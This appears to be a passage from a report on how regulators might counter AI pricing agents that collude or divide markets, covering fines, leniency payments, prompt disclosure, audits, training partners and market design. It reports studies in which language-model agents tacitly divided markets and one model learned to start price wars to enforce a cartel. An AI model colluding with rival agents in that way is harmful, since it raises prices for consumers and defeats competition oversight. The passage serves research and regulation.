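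Fines also work only if the party fined can't easily be replaced. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could respond to a penalty by releasing a slightly changed copy of the agent with a clean record. Fining the company that uses the agent would avoid this problem, but the company may not have intended or foreseen what the agent did. Hammond and colleagues note that it may then be unclear whether anyone is legally responsible.

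Another approach is to protect firms that break a cartel. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) for pricing algorithms, in which the authorities promise to compensate the first firm that cuts its price if its rivals then retaliate. If the promise works, every firm wants to be first, prices fall immediately and the authorities pay nothing.

The idea could be adapted to market division. Suppose firm 2 enters firm 1's product for a round and gains 200, then loses 600 when firm 1 retaliates by making 20 units of firm 2's product. A guaranteed payment of 600 would leave firm 2 with its gain, so it would no longer have a reason to stay out. The promise would not change firm 2's behavior if it stays out from habit and has never considered entering. Firms might also learn to stage entries and retaliation to collect the payment.

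#### Visibility

Jain and Kiran propose that companies disclose the prompts they give to pricing agents and test different wordings in simulations before using them. The simulations seem more useful than the disclosure, because the neutral prompt in their experiment contained nothing that would have alarmed a regulator, and the problem appeared only when two agents used it in the same market.

Idowu and colleagues recommend logging what agents do and running audits, both at random and in response to warning signs. An audit could replay past events under changed conditions, and Tran and Yu have shown how to do this for price cuts. They argue that an enforced cartel needs a different remedy from high prices that result from agents misreading their market. The same distinction should matter for divisions, since a fine does little to correct an agent's mistaken estimate of what it could earn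 elsewhere.

It also matters who can see the records, because regulators need the detail but rivals can use it to check that nobody has broken a division. In the market entry experiment with students, the only groups that sorted perfectly were those whose members could see who had entered. Idowu and colleagues give a real example from container shipping, where the European Commission got companies to stop announcing price increases they had not committed to.

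#### Training partners

Idowu and colleagues suggest changing agents' partners regularly and mixing agents from different developers. They cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues, which found less collusion among language models when there were more agents and more variety among them.

Using different models may be less effective against market division than against high prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of different models divided a market at least as strongly as pairs of the same model. One possible reason is that copies of a model tend to make the same choice, which helps them settle on a common price but not on different products.

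Changing partners can disrupt a pair of firms that depend on each other's learned responses, but it also disrupts a pair of cooks for the same reason. It makes more sense to vary a team's partners during training, so that each agent learns to fill whatever role is free. For competing firms, the choice of training partner can backfire, because agents can learn enforcement from their rivals. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into a model's training, the model learned to start them, although in three of four runs it did so mostly in situations like those where it had practised.

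#### Market design

Changing a market's rules can make a division harder to arrange. Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer's argument that open auctions with rising bids let bidders signal to each other and punish rivals immediately. In the German spectrum auction of 1999, Mannesmann used its opening bid to show T-Mobil which blocks to take, which it could not have done in a single round of sealed bids.

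New competitors can also upset a settled pattern. Until 2012, France's three mobile phone companies all avoided offering low-cost brands, according to a study by Bourreau and colleagues (2021) that Idowu and colleagues describe. When a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered the market, all three launched budget brands to protect their market shares. This evidence comes from a real industry, but the three companies had all avoided the same type of product rather than dividing products among themselves.

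In other settings, a designer who removes the division has to replace its benefits. When researchers disabled the beam in the orchard, for example, the agents often ran out of apples. Limits on how much each agent may pick could protect the apples without giving one agent the best part of the map. A shared reward would remove the motive to exclude others, but agents would still have to learn not to pick too much.
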